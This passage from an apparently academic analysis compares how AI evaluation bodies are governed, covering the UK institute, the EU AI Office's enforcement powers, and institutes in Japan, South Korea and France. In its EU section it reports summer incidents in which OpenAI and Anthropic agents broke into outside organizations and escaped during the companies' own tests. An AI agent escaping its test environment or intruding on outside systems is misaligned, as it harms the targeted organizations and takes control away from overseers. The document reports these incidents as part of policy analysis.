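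Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government had introduced no bill to create them by December 2025. That month, LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed making the institute the regulator. More than 100 parliamentarians from both houses also called for tighter rules that month, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

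Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that there was still no AI bill in September 2026. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the government for one that would address AI's threats to human rights. That aim is broader than the institute's security remit and includes some of the harms that Kyle had excluded.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that can seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict the resources needed to build such systems. But it had no government backing, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

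Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary." The government was considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a "delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

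A law on testing could give the institute a legal right to access models, so that it would not need each company's agreement. It would also give Parliament its first chance to vote on the institute's tasks. Ministers might reasonably worry that developers would share less with a body that could punish them, and a statute would make the mandate harder to update. But the events of September showed that voluntary access can also fail with little warning.

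Parliament's oversight has mostly come after the event. Donelan wrote to the Lords committee a week after Sunak's announcement, and Kyle wrote to Onwurah ten days after his own. Rost points out that nobody is required to tell Parliament when a company refuses early access. Fire-alarm oversight worked in the Anthropic case because a journalist reported it, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned Burnham after reading the story.

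The move to the Cabinet Office may have complicated parliamentary oversight of the institute, because most Commons select committees oversee a particular department. MPs who learned about the institute while overseeing its old department may no longer question the minister responsible for it.

### Fast changes and quiet disagreements

A parliamentary system should change a body's mandate faster than the American system does, and with less open conflict, because fewer actors can block a decision. The British case only partly supports the claim about speed.

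Labour took about seven months after the 2024 election to rename the institute and narrow its mandate, while the Trump administration took less than five months to do the same to the US counterpart. Both governments could act alone because neither institute was established by statute, so the separately elected Congress made little difference in the US. Labour may have felt less urgency because it had fewer objections to the institute it inherited.

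Burnham could abolish the institute's department and move the institute to the center of government almost immediately, whereas an American president would need an act of Congress to abolish the Commerce Department. That may be one reason the White House reportedly built an informal reporting line to the US center instead of moving it.

Open conflict inside the British government has been rarer. Departments have not fought publicly over who should test models, and there has been no sequence of directors leaving within months. Hogarth was still chair in July 2026, under his third prime minister. But British ministers must publicly support collective decisions or resign, so a dispute between departments such as the Home Office and the Cabinet Office might never become public. The departments may also have had less to disagree about, because they broadly agreed on security testing.

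The disagreements that became public mostly involved people outside the cabinet. MPs wanted binding rules, and Hogarth and Clifford criticized the reorganization. None of them could block the government, and the institute's formal tasks stayed much the same, as the spatial model predicts when critics have no veto.

### The five indicators at the end of 2026

1. The prime minister could rewrite the mandate alone, and had just added work on international standards. Narayan had day-to-day political responsibility, but he owed his position to the prime minister. Parliament could fix the institute's tasks only by passing a law, which the government's majority could normally prevent.

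2. Ministers controlled senior appointments in practice, although the exact procedure is unclear. The institute's leaders had no known statutory protection from removal. Hogarth's long tenure therefore probably owed more to ministers' satisfaction with him than to his legal position.

3. The government set the budget, with the Treasury in a strong position, and Parliament approved it. The money was growing, so the threat of a cut gave nobody much influence at the time.

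4. Developers and government departments received results, and the institute published many of its general findings. The prime minister's office decided when to release the November letter. There was no known British equivalent of the American halt, but also no known legal duty that would prevent one.

5. Testing followed the security priorities that Kyle had set out in 2025, most of which the founders had shared. The clearest divergence was over bias. Loss of human control had been on the founders' list all along, but by November 2026 it had become the prime minister's own priority, at least partly because of what the institute had told him.

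## The EU AI Office

Unlike the American and British bodies, the EU AI Office has a detailed statute. Under the AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, the office can demand access to an advanced model, and a developer that refuses risks a large fine. Legally, however, these powers belong to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the office is only part of one Commission department. The statute therefore protects the supervision of models much better than it protects the office itself.

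### A decision first, then a law

The Commission created the office in January 2024, before the European Parliament and the member states had formally adopted the act. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made it part of the department for digital policy and subject to that department's annual management plan. The department had to staff the office with its own officials, and an existing EU program for digital technology covered its operating costs.

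In the decision, the Commission told the office to develop tests for general-purpose AI models and to investigate possible breaches of the coming law. It also told the office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and to contribute to Europe's competitiveness. The British government had separated these two jobs in 2023, but the Commission gave both to the same managers.

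Article 64 of the act requires the Commission to develop expertise in AI through the office, and member states to make the office's work easier. The definition of the office, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, matters more, because it makes the office a "function" of the Commission and treats any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. The commissioners could therefore probably move the staff to another department without anyone else's approval, but they couldn't drop the enforcement duties.

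The office could have been more independent. According to hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), which relays a Euractiv report, the idea of a central office came from the Parliament. Negotiators scaled it down from something like an agency to a part of the Commission with its own budget line. Its autonomy was still a sensitive subject inside the Commission when the decision to establish it was nearly ready.

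### How a case against a model can proceed

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Providers of these models must address chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fundamental rights include protection from discrimination, a subject that British ministers removed from their institute's work.

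A full case would go through these steps:

1. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects under Article 68, warns the office about a model. Article 90 calls this a qualified alert. The office doesn't need an alert to start a case, and an alert doesn't oblige it to act.
2. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information under Article 91.
3. The office evaluates the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do so if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or to the source code itself.
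4. The Commission requires the provider to reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. The Commission imposes a fine. Article 101 limits it to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million.

Articles 65 and 66 create the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The board advises the Commission and helps coordinate national authorities. The office provides the board's secretariat and attends its meetings without a vote. The office must consult the board before evaluating a model, but it can proceed even if most members object.

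### Who can give the office instructions

The Commission's leadership is the office's immediate principal. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology, speaks for it in public, and the Commission as a whole takes the most serious decisions. The Commission is accountable to the European Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers for how it uses the act.

Parliament and the Council must agree to amend the act, and in practice only the Commission can propose an amendment. A Commission that liked how its office was working could decline to propose one, whereas an American agency can't prevent Congress from drafting a bill about it. Once the Commission makes a proposal, Parliament and the Council can change it a good deal.

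The Commission can adjust parts of the act, including the computing threshold for systemic risk, but Parliament and the Council can each check this power alone. Under Article 97, as amended by the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), either can revoke the power at any time or block a single adjustment by objecting within three months. Parliament can also dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that would be a drastic way to correct one office.

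The member states act as a collective principal in the Council, where a decision usually needs 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A single government has much less influence. Its market surveillance authority, which enforces the act nationally, can ask the office to look into an AI system that the office supervises. The office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, but it can refuse if it explains why.

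The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It is a check on the office rather than a principal, because it can't tell the office what to investigate and acts only when somebody brings a case. Still, officials who expect a well-funded developer to appeal have a good reason to choose cases they can prove.

### The code of practice

The act states model providers' duties in fairly general terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025, more than two months late.

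The Commission heard opposite complaints about the drafts. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the act objected that one draft made the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights voluntary. The US government's mission to the EU opposed the code in a letter that April. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the final version, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Most leading developers therefore accepted the code, but it is hard to say how much the Commission or the drafters conceded along the way.

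A second dispute concerned who approves such codes. Under the original act, the Commission could give a code general validity through an implementing act, an executive rule that a committee of member states votes on. A qualified majority against the draft blocks it. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually go ahead, so division among the states already favored the Commission.

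The Omnibus removed this procedure for codes. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), France asked to keep it, arguing that it directly involves the states in decisions whose costs they mostly bear. The final law cites the codes' limited legal effect as a reason for dropping the vote. The Commission must now publish its own assessment of each code and take "utmost account" of the board's opinion. The states therefore advise on codes instead of voting on them, but they still vote on the detailed rules for evaluating models under Article 92.

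### What the Omnibus transferred

The Omnibus is a set of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the law took effect on July 27, 2026. Most public attention went to its delay of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It also moved supervision from national authorities to the office.

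*First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) explains that the original act gave the office supervision of AI systems whose provider had also built the underlying model. The Omnibus makes this power exclusive, with exceptions, and extends it to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group, and to AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. If a developer sells a chatbot built on its own model, the office supervises both. If another company builds a hospital tool on the same model, a national authority normally supervises the tool.

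For the systems it supervises, the office can enter a company's business premises, copy its data, question staff and seal rooms. A national judge may have to authorize the visit and can check whether it is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the company with €20 billion a year. The articles on models contain no comparable power to enter premises.

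Governments accepted this transfer but argued over its limits. The table compares some of the requests they made in February 2026 with the final law.

| State | Request | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Hold the office to the rules on independence and resources that bind national authorities | A right to adequate resources; no matching clause on independence |
| Spain | Don't let the Commission both assess a system before sale and supervise it afterward | The Commission stays responsible, but approved outside bodies must do the tests |
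| Spain | Share outside auditors' findings with national authorities | Included |
| Netherlands, as Finland reported | Protect national powers over law enforcement and justice | Exceptions for police, border and court systems |
| Ireland | Consult national authorities before an investigation | They receive copies of information requests and notice of inspections |
| Sweden | Allow authorities to refuse burdensome requests for help | No such right in the article on assistance |

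A match between a clause and what a state wanted doesn't show that the state caused the clause, since others may have wanted it too and Parliament also negotiated the text. Still, the states mostly obtained information and exceptions, while the Commission kept control over the office's decisions.

Many states may also have been glad to pass some of the work to a central office, which is more attractive to a government that has not yet built its own. Rost reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 states had named both of the national authorities the act requires, and that 14 had named none by the deadline. Rost also cites the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, who saw "signs of serious strain" in the enforcement system.

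### Pressure from outside the EU's institutions

The US government has no formal power over the office, but it opposes foreign regulation of this kind, as Lutnick made clear in his instructions to the American center. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, added to the pressure by asking the Commission to pause the act for two years.

Companies got part of what they wanted when the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The law's stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and national authorities that were not fully set up. Both problems were real, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying contributed.

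The rules for general-purpose models, which affect American developers most, are better evidence. The Commission started enforcing them on August 2, 2026, the date set in the original act. In July it had fined Google a total of €890 million under another digital law, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so American objections had not stopped it from penalizing a large US company. But a government can also press for a gentler investigation or none, and outsiders would rarely hear about it.

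### The first requests for information

The office sent its first formal requests to model providers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.

The first of two sets covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the Commission hasn't published a list of its recipients. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office.

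The requests may not be as binding as lawyers say. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information." Under the Omnibus rules on AI systems, a company has to answer only a request made by formal decision, though it can be fined for a misleading answer to a simple request. Mondaq treats Article 91 requests to model providers as legally binding without making this distinction. A company that ignored one would test whether it was binding, and the office could then issue a stricter demand or evaluate the model itself.

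In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the office had started enforcing the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents that summer in which their agents broke into outside organizations. The office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

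Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The text in Osborne Clarke (2026) applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and the act largely exempts testing and development before release. This is probably one difficulty, because the agents escaped during the companies' own tests. If the exemption covers those tests, the office could lack authority over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development. The companies could argue that a model still in testing isn't yet a product. The office's best counterargument may be that a provider with models already on the market must manage their risks, and that a break-in during testing is evidence of how well it manages them.

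The office also collects information from people outside the developers' management. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and a separate route for companies that build products on someone else's model. But the general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of model providers, so a member of the public who suspects that a developer is ignoring a systemic risk can't use it to report that.

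No fine against a model provider was publicly known by early December. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expected more orders to correct problems than major fines in the first year. He thought having to stop using a system until it complied could hurt a company more than a fine.

### Does the office test models itself?

The office can test models with its own staff or hire others, and it seems to be preparing to do both. In September the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment. Under the 2024 decision, the office must also work on testing with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a scientific team elsewhere in the Commission.

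Outside experts can carry out evaluations under Article 92. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on biological and cyber risks and loss of control. Contractors can quickly provide skills that a government salary won't attract. But they may also work for developers, and an office that can't repeat a contractor's test has to trust the result.

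As of early December, there was no public record of a completed Article 92 evaluation. This is less surprising than it would be for the British institute, which tests routinely. The EU office conducts a formal evaluation when questions to the provider have failed or when there is a systemic risk to investigate. Informal tests may have taken place, since a developer can agree to them without a formal request.

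The Commission chose the office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, from the same department, and expected in 2024 that the office would employ more than 140 people. Many of them would write guidance or promote AI, so the total is a poor guide to how many can test a frontier model. Parliament and the Council evidently saw staffing as a weak point. In the Omnibus, they wrote that the office should have adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. They didn't specify how many staff, so the Commission judges what is adequate.

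The Commission also selects the members of the scientific panel. The act requires them to be independent of AI providers, but they depend on the Commission for their seats, and an expert who sent several unwelcome alerts might not get another term. However, the panel can send an alert without the Commission's permission, so there would be a record even if the Commission ignored it.

### A separate agency or a part of the Commission?

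Public administration scholars have mostly studied how the office's position affects its freedom. Claudio Novelli, Philipp Hacker, Jessica Morley, Jarle Trondal and Luciano Floridi examined this question in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024), which sorts the bodies involved into corporate, national and EU levels and recommends, among other changes, revising the office's institutional design. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) builds on their work and calls the office a "quasi-agency" because it has operational autonomy without legal independence.

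That kind of autonomy lasts only as long as the Commission's leadership permits it. The Commission also negotiates trade with the US, so a commissioner might want to postpone a case against an American developer during tariff talks. An agency with its own legal personality and a director on a fixed term would be harder to stop. It could also leave the promotion of AI to the Commission. Horn and Shepsle's argument suggests that legislators who fear that a future Commission will be less committed should be willing to accept drawbacks in exchange for such protection.

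The case for staying inside the Commission is partly legal. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU legislators can give to an agency. The Commission's power to impose fines is legally more secure, and its staff have experience of investigating large technology companies. The new agency would also need a law, which could take years and would have to be proposed by the Commission against its own interest.

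An agency might not be very independent either. Dehousse argues that rivalry among the EU institutions tends to produce awkward governing boards. If 27 governments each had a seat, the states that host large AI companies could try to slow down cases, although the effect would depend heavily on the voting rule. The present arrangement at least makes it clear that the Commission is responsible when the office does nothing.

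Austria's request suggests an easier change. Legislators could give the office's head a fixed term and require the same impartiality that the act requires of national authorities, while letting the Commission keep the power to impose fines. The Commission could do some of this immediately by revising its 2024 decision and moving the promotion of AI to another unit. A later Commission could reverse that revision just as easily, so it would mainly reduce conflicts of interest and would not protect the office from a change of political leadership.

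So far, the office's mandate has survived one change of commissioner. Thierry Breton, who signed the founding decision, left in September 2024, and Virkkunen took over AI policy that December. She began enforcing the model rules on schedule and secured more powers for the office. This doesn't show how the mandate would fare under a commissioner who opposed the rules. Such a commissioner couldn't repeal them, but could leave posts empty or let investigations go on for years.

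### The five indicators at the end of 2026

1. The Commission could rewrite its own 2024 decision alone, including the office's task of promoting AI. Changing the enforcement duties required a Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the Council. The Omnibus took about eight months, which is fast for an EU law but slow compared with a ministerial statement.

2. The Commission appointed the head and could move that person to another post. The act gives the head no fixed term or special protection from removal.

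3. Parliament and the Council adopted the EU budget, and the Commission decided how many people to assign to the office. Fines go into the general budget, so the office doesn't gain money by imposing them, though it can recover the cost of some investigations.

4. The office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments for the AI systems it supervises. This is a firmer duty than either the American or the British body has, but Article 92 doesn't require it to publish an evaluation of a model. A developer could fail a test without the public learning of it, unless the Commission took further action.

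5. The first requests followed the duties in the act, from security to copyright. The choice to question OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins also matched Virkkunen's public demand that AI stay under human control. There were too few known evaluations to show whose priorities the testing followed.

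## Evaluation bodies shared between ministries in Japan, South Korea and France

The EU's member states have a voting rule for settling disagreements. Japan's AI Safety Institute answers to twelve ministries and agencies, but the charter of its steering committee contains no voting rule. In France, a national security office and a department of the economy ministry steer the evaluation body together. South Korea's institute is a useful comparison because it looks similar but has had one ministry in charge since the start.

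In all three countries, the main principals are part of the executive. One would expect a body shared between ministries to get a broad mandate, because each ministry adds its own subject, and a cautious one, because any ministry can object to work that might embarrass it. One would also expect the ministry that hosts or funds the body to gain influence over time, as the others turn to more pressing business. The evidence on the mandate prediction is fairly good for Japan and patchy for South Korea and France. The evidence on the influence prediction is thin for all three.

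### Japan: twelve ministries and about thirty staff

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) in December 2023, according to its introductory slides, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025). It opened on February 14, 2024, inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). Slides from Japan's Cabinet Office (2024) describe its purpose as studying ways to evaluate AI safety. Kenji Hiramoto, the institute's first secretary-general, told Mynavi News that the government had set it up in about a month and a half (*日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI*, 2026).

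The priorities of Japan's AI Safety Institute pass through several committees. A liaison council run by the Cabinet Office works out government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee then reviews the institute's plans. Under the committee's charter, AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), it meets about once a month. The institute's director chairs it, and the other members are 20 ministry officials and five representatives of public research and technology bodies. A smaller group meets about once a week, made up of institute staff and the committee members from the Cabinet Office and the ministries for communications, education and science, and economy and trade. If the institute needs help coordinating the ministries, it turns to the Cabinet Office.

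The ministries mostly act as a collective principal, but they also lend officials to the institute, and each ministry could presumably withdraw its own without the others' agreement. Losing three people would shrink an office of 30 by a tenth.

AISI Japan has a broad mandate. Its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), includes fairness, privacy, cybersecurity and transparency in its definition of AI safety, and counts psychological and economic harm among the risks. The institute has three jobs: supporting the government with research and evaluation methods, connecting Japanese organizations that work on AI safety, and cooperating with foreign institutes.

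The institute's products are mainly for companies that build or use AI. They include guides to evaluation and red-teaming, an open-source testing tool, a handbook on responding to AI incidents, and advice for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. Working groups deal with robotics and healthcare. The institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. Yet apart from joint exercises with foreign partners, the annual report lists no completed test of a particular frontier model. It lists the institute's ability to carry out its own evaluations as a future task.

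In December 2025 the cabinet adopted a national AI plan that called for immediately doubling the institute's staff and for technical evaluation of AI models. Three months later the institute still had about 30 people, including part-timers, roughly the number Hiramoto had given in February. By the institute's count, its British counterpart had about 200. The annual report, which contains no budget figure, attributes the small staff to a shortage of AI specialists and limits on public-sector pay.

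The cabinet revised the plan on July 14, 2026, with models such as Claude Mythos in mind, and promised to strengthen the institute fundamentally, according to Jiji Press' *サイバー攻撃対策「不断に強化」*. By then the institute had reorganized the six teams it had in March, which included one for standards and one for practical uses of AI. AISI Japan's 2026 introductory slides show three groups, for strategy, evaluation research and safety verification. The institute now plans to build a system for third-party evaluations and use it to test whether people could misuse frontier models. That would bring its work closer to the British institute's, but the new organization chart is weak evidence that the tests have begun.

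Some of the best evidence on shared control comes from the institute's annual report. The institute describes its governance as layered and says it struggles to respond quickly because so many organizations are involved, each with its own rules for handling information. It had some incentive to blame the structure for slow work, but the problem is plausible. A tester who wants to share a dangerous finding may have to satisfy one set of rules at a research laboratory and another at a ministry.

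The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is the most likely to gain from hosting the institute. It oversees the IPA together with the Digital Agency. According to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*, METI promised at the launch to contribute through the IPA and AIST, a national research institute. Both have seats on the steering committee. AISI Japan's 2024 slides list Hiramoto as a former adviser to METI's chief information officer. The institute and METI also jointly run the panel that reviews Japan's AI guidelines for business.

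METI itself has only one seat on the steering committee, whereas the communications ministry and the land and transport ministry have three each. The Cabinet Office is also well placed to influence the institute, because it runs the liaison council and the institute asks it for help with the other ministries. Most of METI's advantages date from the institute's founding, so they don't show that its influence has grown. No public dispute between METI and another ministry has shown whose wishes the institute would follow.

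### South Korea: one ministry and an article in the law

Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister at the time, announced in May 2024 that the government would open an AI safety institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). In October the ministry set the opening for November, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. ETRI lists the institute among its research laboratories, so the institute probably depends on ETRI for administration.

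The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that it was "not a regulatory agency" and promised that safety rules would not become obstacles for companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director*. Twenty-four companies and institutions joined a consortium around the institute. The same article lists a shortage of staff for international cooperation among the drawbacks of being part of ETRI.

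Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers the AI Safety Institute. In the original act, the article appears in a chapter on promoting the sound development of AI and building trust in it (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025). When the National Assembly passed the act, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) presented the institute and a national AI committee as parts of one new system for promoting AI. Removing the article would require another act, but the article alone doesn't guarantee the institute staff or money.

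Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, describes the act as a whole as a mixture of the European emphasis on rights and the American emphasis on promoting industry, with somewhat more weight on promotion. Both the act's general direction and Kim's remarks would give developers little reason to fear heavy regulation.

South Korean ministries share control over national AI strategy more clearly than over the institute. An amendment of January 20, 2026 kept Article 12 but replaced the national committee with a Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The following month, the council and the science ministry issued an action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (Presidential Council, 2026). To draft it, they held about a hundred meetings over three months and consulted a group of vice-ministerial AI officers from across the government, which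 a senior presidential aide chairs.

The plan has twelve strategic areas, from computing infrastructure and regulatory reform to culture and defense, and none has "safety" in its title. Safety work could still come under another heading, such as international initiatives. But a president who wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers may not prioritize the institute.

The institute's subject was also hard to define. *AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, by Yoo, Noh and Cho, two of them from the institute, called AI safety a vague concept for policy. The paper noted that officials used the term alongside overlapping ideas such as trustworthiness, ethics and robustness, and that it was unclear whether it covered only technology or also companies' responsibilities. An institute under one ministry can therefore have an uncertain scope too.

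*日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (Akinai, 2026) reports that the institute's staff presented their policy research and their red-teaming of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, at an October 2026 workshop with their Japanese counterparts. There is too little public evidence on the institute's budget, staff and individual tests to show whether its work changed after the act took effect.

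### France: an institute made of existing bodies

Clara Chappaz, then France's AI minister, announced the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on January 31, 2025, as Indiplomacy reports. Its purpose was to bring together organizations that already existed, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). It has four members:

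- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national institute for computer science research
- LNE, the national measurement laboratory, which by its own count had done more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems before INESIA opened (LNE, 2025)
- PEReN, a government technical unit that helps regulators examine digital platforms

Two authorities steer INESIA. The General Secretariat for Defense and National Security (SGDSN) works for the prime minister and oversees ANSSI. The Directorate General for Enterprises belongs to the economy ministry, which wants French companies to develop and adopt AI. The two could easily disagree. For example, a security official might want to keep a flaw in a French model secret, while an industry official might want a public test that helps sell the model. No such dispute is publicly known.

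AEGE's *Bulletin de veille cyber* (2025) lists INESIA's founding tasks as analyzing risks, evaluating the performance of models and supporting regulation. INESIA took a year to publish its plan for 2026 and 2027, which LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* describes. The plan turns these tasks into three themes and adds shared work on testing infrastructure and research, for a total of eleven projects.

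ANSSI leads the SEPIA project on testing the cybersecurity of products that contain AI, with help from the defense ministry's AI agency. ANSSI and PEReN are to build an open-source library for checking tools that detect AI-generated content. Another project covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, where outsiders mostly have to rely on the developers' own assessments. INESIA must also give evaluation tools to at least 16 national regulators that enforce the EU's AI Act.

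This is a broad program, and LeMagIT notes that its most important products have no public deadlines. The program's delay is weak evidence that shared control slowed it down. Four organizations and two supervisors may have needed a year to agree on it, but France named its AI Act regulators only in September 2025, and INESIA could hardly plan its help for them before that.

INESIA has no known budget or staff total. Its members receive money for evaluation separately. In September 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research program on evaluating AI under a national investment plan (LaLIST, *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA*, 2026). The notice doesn't mention INESIA. According to the Sénat, the SGDSN was due to receive €318 million for 2026, an increase of €23 million, but this pays for ANSSI and other services, so it is a poor guide to spending on AI tests.

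INESIA has no common budget, which may give its members more influence than its formal structure suggests. If Inria has its own money for evaluation research, it can pursue a project that interests the other members only slightly. INESIA's supervisors can ask Inria to change course, but they have less funding to withhold.

The security side looks well placed to gain influence. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reports that ANSSI was already in heavy demand to assess products containing AI when it sought an outside check of SEPIA's methods in August 2026. In October, President Emmanuel Macron devoted a defense council to AI. The SGDSN prepares those meetings, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, so it can raise AI risks directly with the president. By contrast, one of the economy ministry's known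 jobs in INESIA's plan is to hold quarterly briefings on the AI Act. However, the SGDSN was a supervisor of INESIA from the start, and there is no public example of INESIA changing a test to suit it.

### Adding tasks is easier than dropping them

Japan fits the first prediction best. If its evaluation body's 30 staff divided their time equally among the subjects of twelve ministries, each subject would get the equivalent of two and a half people. Guides and working groups are a sensible use of such a small staff and are unlikely to draw objections.

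Sharing an institute between ministries is not the only possible cause of its caution or broad scope. Small staffs and the lack of regulatory power would make most institutes cautious, and South Korea's was cautious under a single ministry. The British founding paper gave one minister's institute a wide range of risks to study. The Japanese institute's scope was already broad by July 2024, when it answered to ten ministries, according to *AI規制について 欧米の動向と日本の状況* (Hiramoto, 2024). The ministries that joined later may have added work, but they didn't create the breadth.

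Shared control may matter more when a government wants to narrow a mandate than when it wants to expand one. British and American ministers dropped founding priorities in 2025, but neither Japan nor France is known to have dropped one. In July 2026 the Japanese institute's slides still listed its three original jobs, and it had added testing for misuse to its plans. A ministry that would resist losing its favorite project has little reason to oppose adding another ministry's, especially if new staff are supposed to do the work.

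New instructions can come quickly. Japan's cabinet revised its plan about three months after Mythos Preview came out, which is fast for a body with twelve ministries above it. A collective principal can evidently act when the same thing alarms its members. Hiring people to carry out the new instructions takes longer.

The evidence doesn't support a conclusion on the second prediction. South Korea's science ministry had control from the start, so it had little left to gain. METI and the SGDSN are well placed, but showing that either gained influence would require yearly budgets, lists of the officials each ministry lends, or records of disputes that one side won.

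| Indicator, late 2026 | Japan | South Korea | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can rewrite the mandate alone | Probably no single ministry; the cabinet can | The National Assembly can change the act; the ministry's freedom within it is unclear | Unclear; two authorities steer jointly |
| Who appoints and removes the head | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who sets the budget | The government, through the host; amount unclear | The science ministry; amount unclear | Members have their own funds; no known common budget |
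| Who receives and releases results | Guides and tools are public; control over sensitive results is unclear | Unclear | Some tools will be public; control over sensitive results is unclear |
| Whose priorities the testing follows | Many ministries' at first; the cabinet's security concerns are gaining weight | Too little evidence | Security and AI Act priorities in the plan; too few known results to judge |

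## The international network of evaluation bodies and joint testing

The network's ten members are the evaluation bodies of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They compare methods and sometimes test a model together. Members can therefore influence one another's work, so they may seem to be among each other's principals.

### Do foreign partners count as principals?

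The 2006 volume edited by Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney defines a principal as an actor that can both grant authority and take it back. An evaluation body's foreign partners can do neither, so they aren't its principals. The British prime minister can't dismiss the head of the US center, and Congress has no vote on the British institute's budget. If every other member left the network, the US center would keep its tasks, staff and money.

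Partners can still offer or withhold useful help. Kenya, for example, can find fluent Swahili speakers to test a model more easily than Britain can. A critical report on a Chinese model is also harder to call biased if two governments sign it instead of one. An evaluation body that values this help has a reason to keep its partners happy, as it does with developers, but both are outsiders with whom it bargains.

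Even the US government is not a principal of the British institute, although it can interrupt the institute's access to American models through the companies. Parliament could stop a British minister from misusing the institute by changing the minister's powers, but no British law on the institute's oversight would stop Washington from asking OpenAI to interrupt access.

### From Seoul to San Diego

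At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, governments signed a statement agreeing to link their institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms. The statement suggested that cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing information and jointly developing evaluations. This wording was too loose for any government to violate, which probably made the statement easier to sign.

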